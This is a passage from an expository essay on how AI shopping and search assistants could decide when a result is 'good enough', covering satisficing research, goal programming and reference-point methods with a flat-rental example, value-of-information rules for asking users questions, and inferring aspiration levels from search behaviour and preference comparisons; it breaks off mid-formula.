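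The kind of task may matter more than the kind of person. Wyszynski, Weber and colleagues, in *Satisficing vs. Maximizing in Prompt Writing*, asked 132 people how they would instruct a chatbot in five imagined situations. The options ranged from a quick, adequate request to a painstaking one, and the researchers scored each person's answers from −2 for satisficing to +2 for maximizing. According to a summary by the company OwnYourAI, the averages were:

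| Situation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Choosing between job offers | 0.38 |
| Creative work | 0.28 |
| Research | 0.10 |
| Feedback on writing | −0.26 |
| Technical support | −0.38 |

Each extra point on a questionnaire about satisficing was associated with a score 0.33 lower, while the gap between job offers and technical support was 0.76, more than twice as large. If an assistant learned from someone's requests for technical help that they settle quickly, it would therefore be unwise to choose a job for them by the same standard. However, the participants only imagined the situations, and they picked from ready-made options instead of writing their own requests.

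The experiment also highlights the effort of telling an assistant what you want, which someone who looks for a flat alone never has to put into words. A satisficer who writes a short request may have a low standard or may just not feel like typing out a demanding one.

*Delegating Consumer Choice to AI* (Majerová, Nadányiová and Pátík, 2026) surveyed 420 members of Generation Z in the Czech Republic. Respondents generally viewed delegating purchases to AI positively, particularly for physical products. They were more willing to pay extra for an AI recommendation when the purchase was reasoned and involved a larger investment. These answers describe what people expect from delegating a choice, not how satisfied they are afterward.

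People are less willing to use AI when it would act instead of advise. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared the two for the same task and found that people more often declined AI altogether when it would carry out the action. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an assistant complete a purchase on its own.

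### What current assistants do

Meta and OpenAI both launched personal agents in September 2026. Meta's agent, Muse, can look for a gift and keep comparing options after the user closes the app. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that the user must still approve each purchase separately, even if they have already connected the shop and saved a payment method. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Silicon Santa and the art of outsourcing Christmas shopping* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a present under €50 that arrives by Christmas Eve, for an uncle who likes woodworking and bad puns but has enough clamps. The user goes to bed and can wake to find a tool in a virtual basket, then decide whether to buy it.

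The price, the date and the ban on clamps are thresholds that any present can pass or fail, but "likes woodworking" sets no threshold, so Muse has to judge how well each present fits and how long to keep looking for a better one. The user can reject Muse's choice at the approval step, but a user who sees only one basket has little idea what else was available.

OpenAI's agents, called Dots, also keep searching within limits. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes them watching several websites for flats that match a user's budget and preferences. In another example, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

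The television example shows that an assistant can go on searching after the user has stopped. The user gains $300 if the shop refunds the difference, but otherwise only learns that they paid too much. After the user has signed a year's lease on a flat, further searching would mostly produce news they can't act on, so they could sensibly ask an assistant to report cheaper televisions but not better flats.

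Approval before payment is useful even when the assistant has chosen well. *Preference Is Not Permission* argues that a strong recommendation alone does not justify an autonomous purchase. Whether the purchase is justified also depends on how good the evidence about the product is, whether the user can reverse the purchase, how the price compares with what they usually spend, and whether any pressure to buy quickly is credible. An assistant might therefore be right to stop searching when it finds a rug that meets the user's threshold, but still need approval to buy it if the shop doesn't accept returns.

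Developers may also have a reason to prefer that a search end in a purchase. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. A company paid this way earns nothing when its assistant reports that no present was good enough, and if the cut is a percentage, it earns more from a more expensive present. That doesn't show that Muse favours purchases or higher prices, but a user who sees only the chosen item can't tell whether the assistant stopped at their standard or at one that suits the seller. An assistant that stops at good enough should therefore at least state the threshold it used.

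OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, favours following the user's stated wishes. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as its own goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously, because it values people's autonomy and doesn't want to decide for them what is good for society.

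That passage is about society's good, not the user's own, but similar reasoning applies to an assistant that cuts a search short because maximizers tend to be less happy. The assistant would be setting aside a request because of a general theory about what is good for people. The theory is also weak support for cutting the search short, since most of the evidence is about people who did their own searching.

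The chain of command also applies to standards that a user hasn't stated. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the document, explicit instructions outrank implicit ones at the same level of authority, and later instructions outrank earlier ones that are equally explicit. By these rules, an assistant should use an inferred aspiration level to decide when to stop only if the user has given no explicit instruction about stopping, such as a request to keep looking.

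## Asking users what would be good enough

An assistant can learn a user's aspiration level by asking for it. Most people looking for a flat can name a rent they can afford and a commute they can bear, though few have a single score in mind. Andrzej Wierzbicki, who developed decision aids, wrote in *The Use of Reference Objective Levels in Group Assessment of Solutions* (1979) that there is strong evidence that people think in goals or desirable levels more than in utilities. These levels are harder to use when they conflict.

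### Two limits that no flat meets

Suppose the user wants to pay at most €1,000 a month and commute for at most 30 minutes. The assistant finds four flats.

| Flat | Rent | Commute | Over the rent limit | Over the commute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €980 | 45 min | – | 15 min |
| B | €1,090 | 38 min | €90 | 8 min |
| C | €1,180 | 29 min | €180 | – |
| D | €1,300 | 20 min | €300 | – |

The simplest method rejects every flat that breaks either limit, so here it returns nothing. The assistant should then explain that keeping to €1,000 means commuting for 45 minutes, and keeping to 30 minutes means paying at least €1,180. It can then ask which limit the user could relax, and by how much. If the user says neither, the assistant should report that nothing suitable is available and offer to watch for new listings.

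Goal programming returns the flat that comes closest to the limits. According to MCDM Society's *Short MCDM History*, the essence of the method appeared in a 1955 article by Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson, and the name in a 1961 book by the first two. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations*, describe it as meeting goals "as closely as possible". For each goal *i*, let *d*<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> be the amount by which an option exceeds the goal and *d*<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup> the amount by which it falls below. The method picks the option that minimizes

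Σ (*w*<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup>*d*<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> + *w*<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup>*d*<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup>),

where the weights *w* express how much each kind of miss matters. A rent below €1,000 is no problem for the user, so that weight is zero, and so is the weight on a commute under 30 minutes.

The assistant still needs to know how many euros a minute is worth to the user. If each extra minute of commuting is as bad as €10 more in monthly rent, the totals are 150 for A, 170 for B, 180 for C and 300 for D, and the method returns A. Above €12 a minute, it returns C. The most useful next question is therefore whether the user would rather go 15 minutes over on the commute or €180 over on the rent.

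This method never returns B, however much a minute is worth. A ranks above B if a minute is worth less than about €12.90, and C ranks above B if a minute is worth more than €11.25, so at least one of them always ranks above it. Yet a user could sensibly prefer B, because it misses both limits by a little instead of missing one by a lot.

Charnes and Cooper also allow strict priorities, under which no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. If rent comes first, the method returns A. If the commute comes first, C and D both meet the limit, and the method returns C because its rent is lower. Strict priorities suit a user who cannot pay more than €1,000, but they misrepresent someone who would gladly pay €1,010 to save half an hour.

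Goal programming also stops distinguishing between options once they meet every goal. A flat for €900 with a 20-minute commute and one for €1,000 with a 30-minute commute both score zero, so an assistant that had found them could recommend the worse one.

### Stating, seeing and revising

In *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, Wierzbicki (1980) designed a method that avoids this fault. He imagines a boss who states aspiration levels and a staff who work out what is attainable and propose plans. The boss either accepts a plan or changes the levels and has the staff try again.

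With a user as the boss and an assistant as the staff, the assistant begins by describing the market: rents from €980 to €1,300 and commutes from 20 to 45 minutes. The user then states a desired level for each, which together form the reference point. The assistant scores each flat with an achievement function. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) gives a version for attributes that should be small:

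*S* = max<sub>i</sub> (*f*<sub>i</sub> − *z*<sub>i</sub>)/*ρ*<sub>i</sub> + *λ* Σ<sub>i</sub> (*f*<sub>i</sub> − *z*<sub>i</sub>)/*ρ*<sub>i</sub>.

Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is the flat's rent or commute, *z*<sub>i</sub> is the level the user asked for, *ρ*<sub>i</sub> puts euros and minutes on a common scale, and *λ* is a small positive number. The assistant picks the flat with the lowest *S*. The first term measures the worst miss. The second mainly breaks ties, so that the assistant never picks a flat if another is better in one respect and no worse in the other.

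If €100 counts the same as 10 minutes, the worst misses are 1.5 for A, 0.9 for B, 1.8 for C and 3.0 for D. The method returns B, which goal programming could not reach.

Wierzbicki's procedure also produces alternatives by shifting one desired level at a time and searching again. The size of the shift is the distance between what the user asked for and what the search found, about 1.2 units here. Lowering the desired rent to €880 produces A, and lowering the desired commute to 18 minutes produces C. The user now has three flats to compare and can choose one or change a level. If they raise the levels to €1,100 and 40 minutes, B meets both and its score drops below zero, so the assistant knows the request can be met with some margin.

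| Method | Returns | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on each attribute | Nothing | Which limit could move, and how far? |
| Goal programming at €10 a minute | A | Would you rather be 15 minutes over or €180 over? |
| Goal programming with strict priorities | A if rent comes first, C if the commute does | Is that limit really firm? |
| Reference point | B, with A and C as alternatives | Is one of these acceptable, or would you change a level? |

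Wierzbicki proves that by changing the stated levels, the boss can obtain any attainable plan that no other plan beats outright, whatever the staff prefer. For example, a user who asks for €1,300 and 20 minutes gets D. This protection matters if the assistant's developer earns more from some flats than from others. But it assumes that the staff propose plans honestly, and they can still use their own preferences to allocate whatever is left over once the levels are met. A user who says that €1,300 and 45 minutes would be fine has accepted all four flats, so the assistant chooses between them by its own ranking.

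Simon's house seller takes the first offer that is good enough, but Wierzbicki's staff look for a plan that meets the levels and can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Wierzbicki anticipated the objection that people satisfice because they have no time to optimize, and replied that the time allotted to the staff can be part of the problem they solve. An assistant could also combine the two approaches by stopping at the first flat, or the first page of flats, with a score of zero or below. It would use the achievement function only if nothing qualified, to find the flat that came closest.

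### Whether people stick to the limits they state

Job seekers provide some of the best evidence, because economists can ask them the lowest wage they would accept and then see which offers they take. In *A Contribution to the Empirics of Reservation Wages*, Krueger and Mueller (2016) used weekly surveys of about 6,000 unemployed workers in New Jersey, each followed for up to 24 weeks. The surveys recorded the wages of 1,499 job offers. The researchers compared each offer with the minimum the person had stated in an earlier interview, so that people could not adjust that minimum to fit a decision they had already made.

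Workers accepted 44% of the offers that paid less than their stated minimum. They were 24 percentage points more likely to accept an offer at or above the minimum than one below it, and the minimum predicted acceptance better than their previous wage did. But an assistant that rejected every offer below the minimum would have turned down many jobs that workers wanted.

Some of these apparent violations may be errors in converting salaries to hourly pay. Others probably reflect what the question left out. A job that pays less than the worker's stated minimum may be close to home or offer good benefits, and workers who turned down better-paid offers more often cited working conditions or transport. Only about 10% of the people contacted took part, so the exact percentages may not hold for job seekers in general. Even so, someone who gives €1,000 as their limit is probably imagining an ordinary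 flat at that price, and may happily pay €1,040 for one with a garden.

Accepted job offers can also comfortably exceed the stated minimum. Berkhout's *Reservation Wages and Starting Wages* found that, in a large sample of recent Dutch graduates, accepted wages were on average almost 8% higher than the minimums the graduates had given. This is what we should expect if people accept any offer that meets their minimum, because most such offers also exceed it. The option someone accepts therefore reveals little, on its own, about the minimum they would have accepted.

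People also seem to base their minimums on figures they already know. Davis and Krolikowski (2024), in *Reservation Wages Revisited*, surveyed people receiving unemployment benefits in Illinois in 2018 and 2019. Soon after losing their jobs, respondents set their minimums about 4% below their previous wage on average. A standard job-search model, adjusted to their circumstances, implied that they should have set them about 25% below it. The model leaves out savings and learning, so the gap does not prove they were mistaken. But Krueger and Mueller found a similar gap and suggest that many workers either misjudge their prospects or anchor on their old wage.

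A tenant who now pays €850 might likewise give €850 as the limit in a city where nothing costs less than €950. Describing the market before asking, as Wierzbicki's procedure does, would help that tenant give a realistic answer, but it could also create a new anchor. If the assistant opens with flats at €1,300, then €1,200 may start to sound reasonable, so it is safer to describe the full range than a few chosen examples.

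Market researchers have found a related problem with absolute limits. In conjoint analysis, people judge products described by several attributes, and some versions first ask which levels of an attribute are completely unacceptable. In an experiment in *Completely Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Kieger and Bansal, 1988), respondents often ignored those earlier answers when they judged whole products, and the wording of the instructions made a difference. *An Examination of the Use of Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis* (Mehta, Moore and Pavia, 1992) found that, with one widely sold interviewing program, giving an "unacceptable" level a low score predicted people's preferences better than eliminating every product that had it.

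An assistant should therefore treat most stated limits as strong preferences, and occasionally show an option that narrowly misses one, clearly marking which limit it misses. Some limits are absolute, such as a wheelchair user's need for step-free access. To find out whether a limit is absolute, the assistant can ask if the user would want to see an exceptional flat that broke it.

### When a question is worth asking

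Every question takes some of the user's time, and the answer may make no difference. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a rule for deciding. The assistant estimates how good its best choice would be if it acted now, *V*(now), and how good its best choice would be after each possible answer *y*. With *c* as the cost of asking, the net value of a question is

Σ<sub>y</sub> P(*y*) *V*(after *y*) − *V*(now) − *c*.

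The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive one.

In the flat example, suppose the assistant thinks a minute of commuting is equally likely to be worth €5 or €20 a month to the user. If it doesn't ask, its best choice under goal programming is C, which is €180 over the rent limit whatever a minute is worth, because the cost of A would average €187.50. If it asks, it can choose A for a user who says €5, at a cost of €75, and C for one who says €20. The average cost falls to €127.50, so the answer is worth €52.50 a month, far more than the few seconds of the user's time are worth.

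By contrast, asking whether the user's absolute maximum is 46 or 50 minutes is pointless, because no flat has a commute in that range. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues more generally that an answer has no informational value if it doesn't change what the agent believes, what it may do, or how good its possible actions are.

Asking for an overall standard can also be of little use. Suppose flats score evenly from 0 to 100, and the user's aspiration level is equally likely to be 60 or 90. An assistant that doesn't ask can search for a flat that scores at least 90, which satisfies the user in either case and takes ten looks on average. Asking reduces the average to 6.25 looks. If each look loses the user 0.02 points, asking saves less than a tenth of a point, so it isn't worthwhile if answering takes even the half point of attention needed to read one listing. If each look loses the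 user 2 points, asking saves 7.5. When extra looks lose the user little, the assistant has more reason to ask about conflicts between limits than about how high the standard is, unless errors in its scores make a longer search risky.

### Language models that ask

Dong and colleagues tested their rule with two language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one task, the model saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. In another, it shopped for a product after the researchers removed details from the request. They compared the rule with asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model reported enough confidence, and asking nothing. The rule did at least as well as the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

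The table shows Gemini's net score in a guessing game where a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. Each question reduced the score.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty for each question was very high, the rule still led to too many questions, and asking none would have been better. The best fixed number of questions was 15 at the lowest penalty but five at a penalty of 0.05. The researchers allowed only questions with a fixed set of answers and assumed that each one was equally tiresome, though a real user may enjoy the first question and resent later ones.

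Users can also correct an assistant after it acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in its rule for whether to ask. On a set of household tasks, an assistant using this rule satisfied 56–59% of a simulated user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. When corrections were easy, it often calculated that acting first was just as good. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt this way, and they asked fewer questions the more they reasoned.

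An assistant that proposes a flat can rely on the user to correct it, since the user can easily say that the commute is too long. In Wierzbicki's method, the user similarly revises an aspiration level after seeing each proposal. But an assistant that is about to sign a lease should first ask the user what would be good enough.

These rules depend on the model's guess about what an answer will be worth, which may be poor. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) studies web agents that ask about preferences they may need for later tasks. The agent's predictions of a question's value had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with its true value. A penalty for each question still helped, because without it the agent asked 1.79 times as many questions and its net benefit to the user fell. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that looking only one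 question ahead can also undervalue a question that has little value on its own but makes a better one possible. For instance, asking whether the user works from home is of little use until the assistant asks how many days a week they commute.

Most of these systems ask what the user prefers or means and then look for the option that fits best, without asking what would be good enough. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) similarly models a user whose satisfaction depends on how closely the result matches their true preferences and how many questions they had to answer. The model doesn't include a point at which the match is good enough.

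The nearest exception is a system from the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, described in *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026). It uses a language model to turn ordinary requests into weights, limits or reference points for an optimization program. In a sample conversation, the user asks for a balance between cost and speed and gets a plan that costs €9,000 and takes 36 minutes per order. The user then asks for something around 30 minutes. The program treats 30 as a reference point and returns a plan that takes 34 minutes and costs €25,000. When the user objects to the price and asks for something in between, the program returns one that takes 35 minutes and costs €14,000.

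A plan that took exactly 30 minutes was available for €100,000. Returning a 34-minute plan was sensible for a user who wanted a balance, but it would have been wrong for one who had promised customers delivery in half an hour. The word "around" doesn't show which kind of user is asking. ParetoChat tells the user how it interpreted each request, so the user can correct it. This matters because Ceyhan found translation errors when applying the system to real courier data.

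Ceyhan also describes an older method, NIMBUS, that lets users say more directly what would be enough. After seeing a solution, the user can say that an objective should improve, improve only up to a stated level, stay as it is, or be allowed to get worse. A user shown flat B could ask to shorten the commute only to 30 minutes and accept a higher rent in exchange.

In tests against NIMBUS and a reference point method, ParetoChat needed to show fewer solutions, but the quality of its solutions was less consistent. A language model played the user and rated each solution with a hidden formula that always gave higher scores to solutions closer to the ideal. The tests therefore measured how near the system came to the best compromise. They could not show whether it recognised when a user already had a good enough solution. Testing that would require a real user, or a simulated one with an aspiration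 level, meaning a level of quality the user would accept as good enough.

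## Inferring an aspiration level from what a user does

Asking users what they would accept takes up their time, and people often accept options below the limits they state. An assistant can also infer what a user finds good enough from how they have searched before.

Suppose a user looks at flats one at a time. The assistant scores them 55, 62, 71 and 84, and the user takes the last one. If the user has a fixed aspiration level and takes the first flat that meets it, the level is above 71, the highest score they passed over, and at most 84, the score they accepted. In a second search, the user passes over flats scored 60 and 78 and takes one scored 90, so the level is above 78 and at most 90. Together, the two searches put it above 78 and at most 84.

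More searches would narrow the range, but slowly. If scores are evenly spread and the true level is 80, ten searches would leave a range about four points wide on average, and few people rent ten flats. A developer could start from what is known about other users. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) shows that how often people in a population choose each option can partly reveal how their aspiration levels vary, even when nobody recorded the order in which they looked. But the result assumes that everyone values the options alike, which is rarely true of flats.

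### Allowing for noise

People don't apply a standard exactly, and an assistant's scores contain errors. A user with a level of 80 might pass over an 82 and take a 77. To allow for this, suppose that a random error affects each decision and that these errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The chance that a user with level *a* stops at a flat scoring *x* is then Φ((*x* − *a*)/*s*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. If the user passes over flats *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n−1</sub> and stops at *x*<sub>n</sub>, the likelihood of that search is

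*L*(*a*) = Φ((*x*<sub>n</sub> − *a*)/*s*) × ∏<sub>i<n</sub> [1 − Φ((*x*<sub>i</sub> − *a*)/*s*)].

Multiplying the likelihoods of the two searches shows how well each level explains both. The table uses errors of 5 points.

| Aspiration level | Likelihood of both searches |
|---|---|
| 70 | 0.02 |
| 75 | 0.21 |
| 81 | 0.50 |
| 85 | 0.32 |
| 90 | 0.06 |

The best estimate is 81, the middle of the earlier range. But if every level was equally plausible beforehand, there is only about a 50% chance that the true level lies between 78 and 84, and about a 90% chance that it lies between 74 and 88.

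A record of what the user looked at can also show whether they satisfice at all. Dean's lecture slides, *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (2017), derive two predictions. A satisficer should choose the last option they looked at, unless they have looked at everything, and the value of the best option so far should predict whether they continue. A user who views flats with values of 55, 84, 71 and 60 and then returns to the 84 doesn't fit the first prediction. They may have planned to view four flats whatever they found. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes another possibility, that people stop when they no longer learn anything from new results.

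### Level or search cost

A maximizer could produce the same two searches. By the reservation-value formula, a threshold of 84 corresponds to a search cost of about 1.3 points per look, and a threshold of 78 to about 2.4. The likelihood of the observed searches depends only on the threshold, so more searches of the same kind can't show whether the threshold comes from the user's standards or from a search cost in that range.

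Explanations in between fit equally well. Each user in the table stops at 80, but the score above which they gain nothing from a better flat varies from user to user.

| Better flats add nothing above | Cost per look | Threshold now | Threshold if looking were 100 times easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Almost 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 86 | 1 | 80 | 86 |
| 100 | 2 | 80 | 98 |

The last column suggests a way to test whether a user is a pure maximizer. Even if an assistant only cuts the effort of each look to a tenth, a pure maximizer's threshold should rise from between 78 and 84 to between 93 and 95. A user who then accepts an option scoring 88 is probably not a pure maximizer. If the user rejects it, they have probably raised their old aspiration level.

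Another test is to offer to keep looking, at no effort or risk to the user. After the user settles on the 84, the assistant could offer to hold that flat, check twenty more overnight and get in touch only if one is better. The chance of finding a better one is 97%, and the expected gain is about 11 points. A pure maximizer has no reason to refuse, while a user who is content with the 84 may well refuse. Acceptance is less informative, because a contented user might also take a better flat that turned up without any effort. Showing the user a 95 would be even less informative, since both kinds of user would probably take it.

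Where a user stops also depends on what they believe about the market. A maximizer who wrongly thinks that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 90 would stop at 80 even if each look lowered their final score by only about 0.6 points. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone doesn't generally reveal both what people want and what they believe. Researchers can sometimes infer beliefs when they already know the goal, for example by assuming that a server in a game wants to win it. An assistant trying to infer the goal could first describe the market accurately, which would make false beliefs a less likely reason for stopping.

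Comparing decisions made at different stakes can help too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers an observer who sees someone's final decisions in at least two situations that differ in the cost of stopping with the wrong answer. The observer can test whether the decisions fit optimal stopping, and can estimate the costs of stopping and of continuing. Even with unlimited data, these estimates are ranges of possible values. An assistant might compare how a user searches for a weekend rental and for a year's lease, although the user may simply have different standards for the two.

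### An experiment that recorded the search

Caplin and Dean (2011) point out in *Search, choice, and revealed preference* that when the order of search is unknown, any pattern of final choices is consistent with satisficing. Whatever someone chose, they may have seen it first and found it good enough.

In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Caplin, Dean and Martin recorded the provisional choices of New York University students as they searched among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money. Each amount was written in words as a sum with either three or seven additions and subtractions, so working out its value took some effort. The amounts averaged about $4 and could not exceed $35.

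In the main experiment, 76 students completed 1,066 rounds in total, each lasting up to two minutes. They could change their selection at any time, but only the amount selected at a random moment counted, and they learned which moment only afterwards. This gave them a reason to keep their selection on the best amount they had found so far.

Sixty-eight of the students switched to higher amounts much more consistently than chance would explain, as expected if people evaluate options one by one and keep the best. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the level at which these students stopped, using the likelihood formula above with errors of $1. The last column of the table shows how often students kept searching below the estimated level and stopped above it. Stopping at random would give 50%.

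| Options | Operations in each sum | Estimated level | Decisions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | $9.54 | 90% |
| 10 | 7 | $6.36 | 81% |
| 20 | 3 | $11.18 | 87% |
| 20 | 7 | $9.95 | 78% |
| 40 | 3 | $15.54 | 82% |
| 40 | 7 | $10.84 | 78% |

A fixed level therefore describes most decisions, but six of the 68 students followed the estimated levels less than half the time. The researchers assumed that all students facing the same kind of list shared one level, so some of these six may have followed a different level of their own.

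Other explanations fit the data worse. If students had searched for a fixed time, those who found a large amount immediately would have kept looking, but they stopped quickly. If students had checked every option and made arithmetic mistakes, they would have missed the best amount in about 44% of rounds with 40 long sums, but they missed it in 81%.

The experiment also made looking harder by using longer sums, which take more effort. The students' aspiration levels fell, as a maximizer's would. A student who simply thought $9.50 was enough would have had no reason to settle for $6.36 when the sums got longer.

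The students didn't behave quite like maximizers either. A maximizer's threshold depends on the effort of one more look and the likely gain from it, not on how many options are on the screen, yet the students' levels rose with the number of options. In a version of the experiment without a time limit, where only the final choice counted, the levels for the shorter sums were about $10, $12 and $16, from the shortest list to the longest. By the reservation-value formula, a maximizer would have these thresholds if the effort of checking an amount were equivalent to losing 32, 21 and 6 cents. It is hard to see why the same kind of sum would be five times as tiresome to check in a list of 10 as in a list of 40.

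In the main experiment, a maximizer should also have lowered their threshold over time, because later finds were less likely to count. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that students did this, and suggest the students may have been following a rule of thumb, as Simon proposed. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes while they chose under time pressure, and likewise found a stopping rule that combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

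These students were choosing between amounts of money, and most would presumably have been glad of more, so their levels are weak evidence about whether people can be content with a flat that isn't the best. But the results are a reason not to reuse an old threshold when an assistant changes the search. The level was more than twice as high with 40 short sums as with 10 long ones, and an assistant can find more options and make each one easier to examine.

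### Goals and mistakes

Each of these tests assumes that users respond sensibly to their circumstances. If a user still stops at 80 after an assistant has made searching almost effortless, they may be content with an 80, or they may want the best and not have noticed how easy searching has become.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general limit on what behaviour can reveal. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The person's policy π is what they would do in every situation. An observer who knows π must find a planner and a reward function that together produce it:

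*p*(*R*) = π.

Every reward function fits the user's behaviour under some planner, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the user's policy π regardless. So even if an assistant knew exactly how a user would act in every possible search, including searches with free looks, it couldn't rule out any goal. The user might even want the worst flat and choose wrongly every time. Without further assumptions, an assistant that acts on a goal consistent with the behaviour could fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

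Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. One very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and just follows π. Another is that they want only to do whatever π prescribes. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length of an explanation, so someone who competently seeks good flats is about as simple to describe as someone who seeks bad flats and always does the opposite of what would get them.

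They also argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than these absurd ones, because it has to specify people's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is weaker, and they acknowledge that it is mostly qualitative. The absurd explanations still have to include the whole policy, and the shortest description of the policy might go through the person's real goals and biases. Similar reasoning would also seem to imply that simplicity can't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions. But these objections don't solve the problem of the reversed explanation, which is still about as simple as the reasonable one.

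A more practical reply is that an assistant doesn't have to consider every possible goal. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that it needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want Bob's money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. Seeing how she reasons could settle the question. So could watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, although interpreting her play would still require assumptions about her.

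For the flat search, reasonable assumptions might be that users don't want bad flats, that they notice when searching gets much easier, and that they usually mean what they say about why they stopped. These assumptions make the free-look offer useful evidence again, but they can still be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as small as question order.

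*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies what an observer can infer from the behaviour of someone who is still learning to choose well, such as a person new to a city. If the observer assumes only that the person's choices approach the best ones on average over time, the observer can generally learn which action the person prefers in each situation, but not how they rank the others. That isn't enough to find an aspiration level, because knowing that a user would choose an option scoring 98 over everything else doesn't show whether one scoring 80 would do. Under the stronger assumption that the person chooses worse options less often, the observer can estimate the full reward function, with an error that depends on how often the person has faced each situation.

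### What comparisons leave out

Assistants mostly learn from comparisons, which reveal even less about a user's aspiration level than a search does. Suppose someone prefers a flat scoring 84 to one scoring 71. That preference is consistent with an aspiration level of 60, which both flats meet, 80, which only the first meets, or 90, which neither meets.

Comparisons can also mislead about how much better one answer is than another, because people have limited attention. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds of choosing one answer over another as

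*η* + *β*Δ,

where Δ is how much better the answer would seem after careful thought, *β* is how much attention the person pays to the difference, and *η* is a bias, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. People may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that hardly anyone notices. Comparisons alone can't distinguish these cases.

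Response times could reveal more about a user's preferences than choices alone. Xing analyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their response times carried information about how much closer one bar was than the other, while their choices revealed almost nothing about this. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A slow choice between two drafts may therefore mean that they are close in quality, but it doesn't show whether either is acceptable.

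The answer someone prefers can also fail a requirement that matters to them. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared which of two answers clinicians chose with how the same clinicians rated each answer's safety. They rated the chosen answer no safer than the rejected one in 39% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the safety criterion.

Adding a question about a fixed standard can supply the missing information. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, ask whether each answer clears a lower bar and a higher one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and an answer has a 90% chance of clearing the lower bar and a 30% chance of clearing the higher one. If judgements of its quality follow a bell curve with mean *r* and standard deviation *s*, then

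*r* = 1.28*s* and *r* − 1 = −0.52*s*,

which gives *r* ≈ 0.71 and *s* ≈ 0.55. The two bars fix the answer's position on an absolute scale, which comparisons can't do.

But existing datasets often lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them using other reward models and language models acting as judges. They then set the bars at chosen percentiles of the resulting scores. An answer that clears a bar scores higher than a certain share of other answers, but a particular user may still not find it good enough.

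Some datasets do let people reject both answers. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators can mark both responses as invalid, but the instructions tell them to do so only for egregious problems. If both answers could be improved but have no critical errors, annotators must still pick one. An answer can therefore avoid rejection and still be far below what a user would accept.

Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, has a broader "both are bad" button. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, treat a vote for it as a sign that the better answer falls below the voter's threshold *r*:

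max(*q*<sub>a</sub>, *q*<sub>b</sub>) < *r*,

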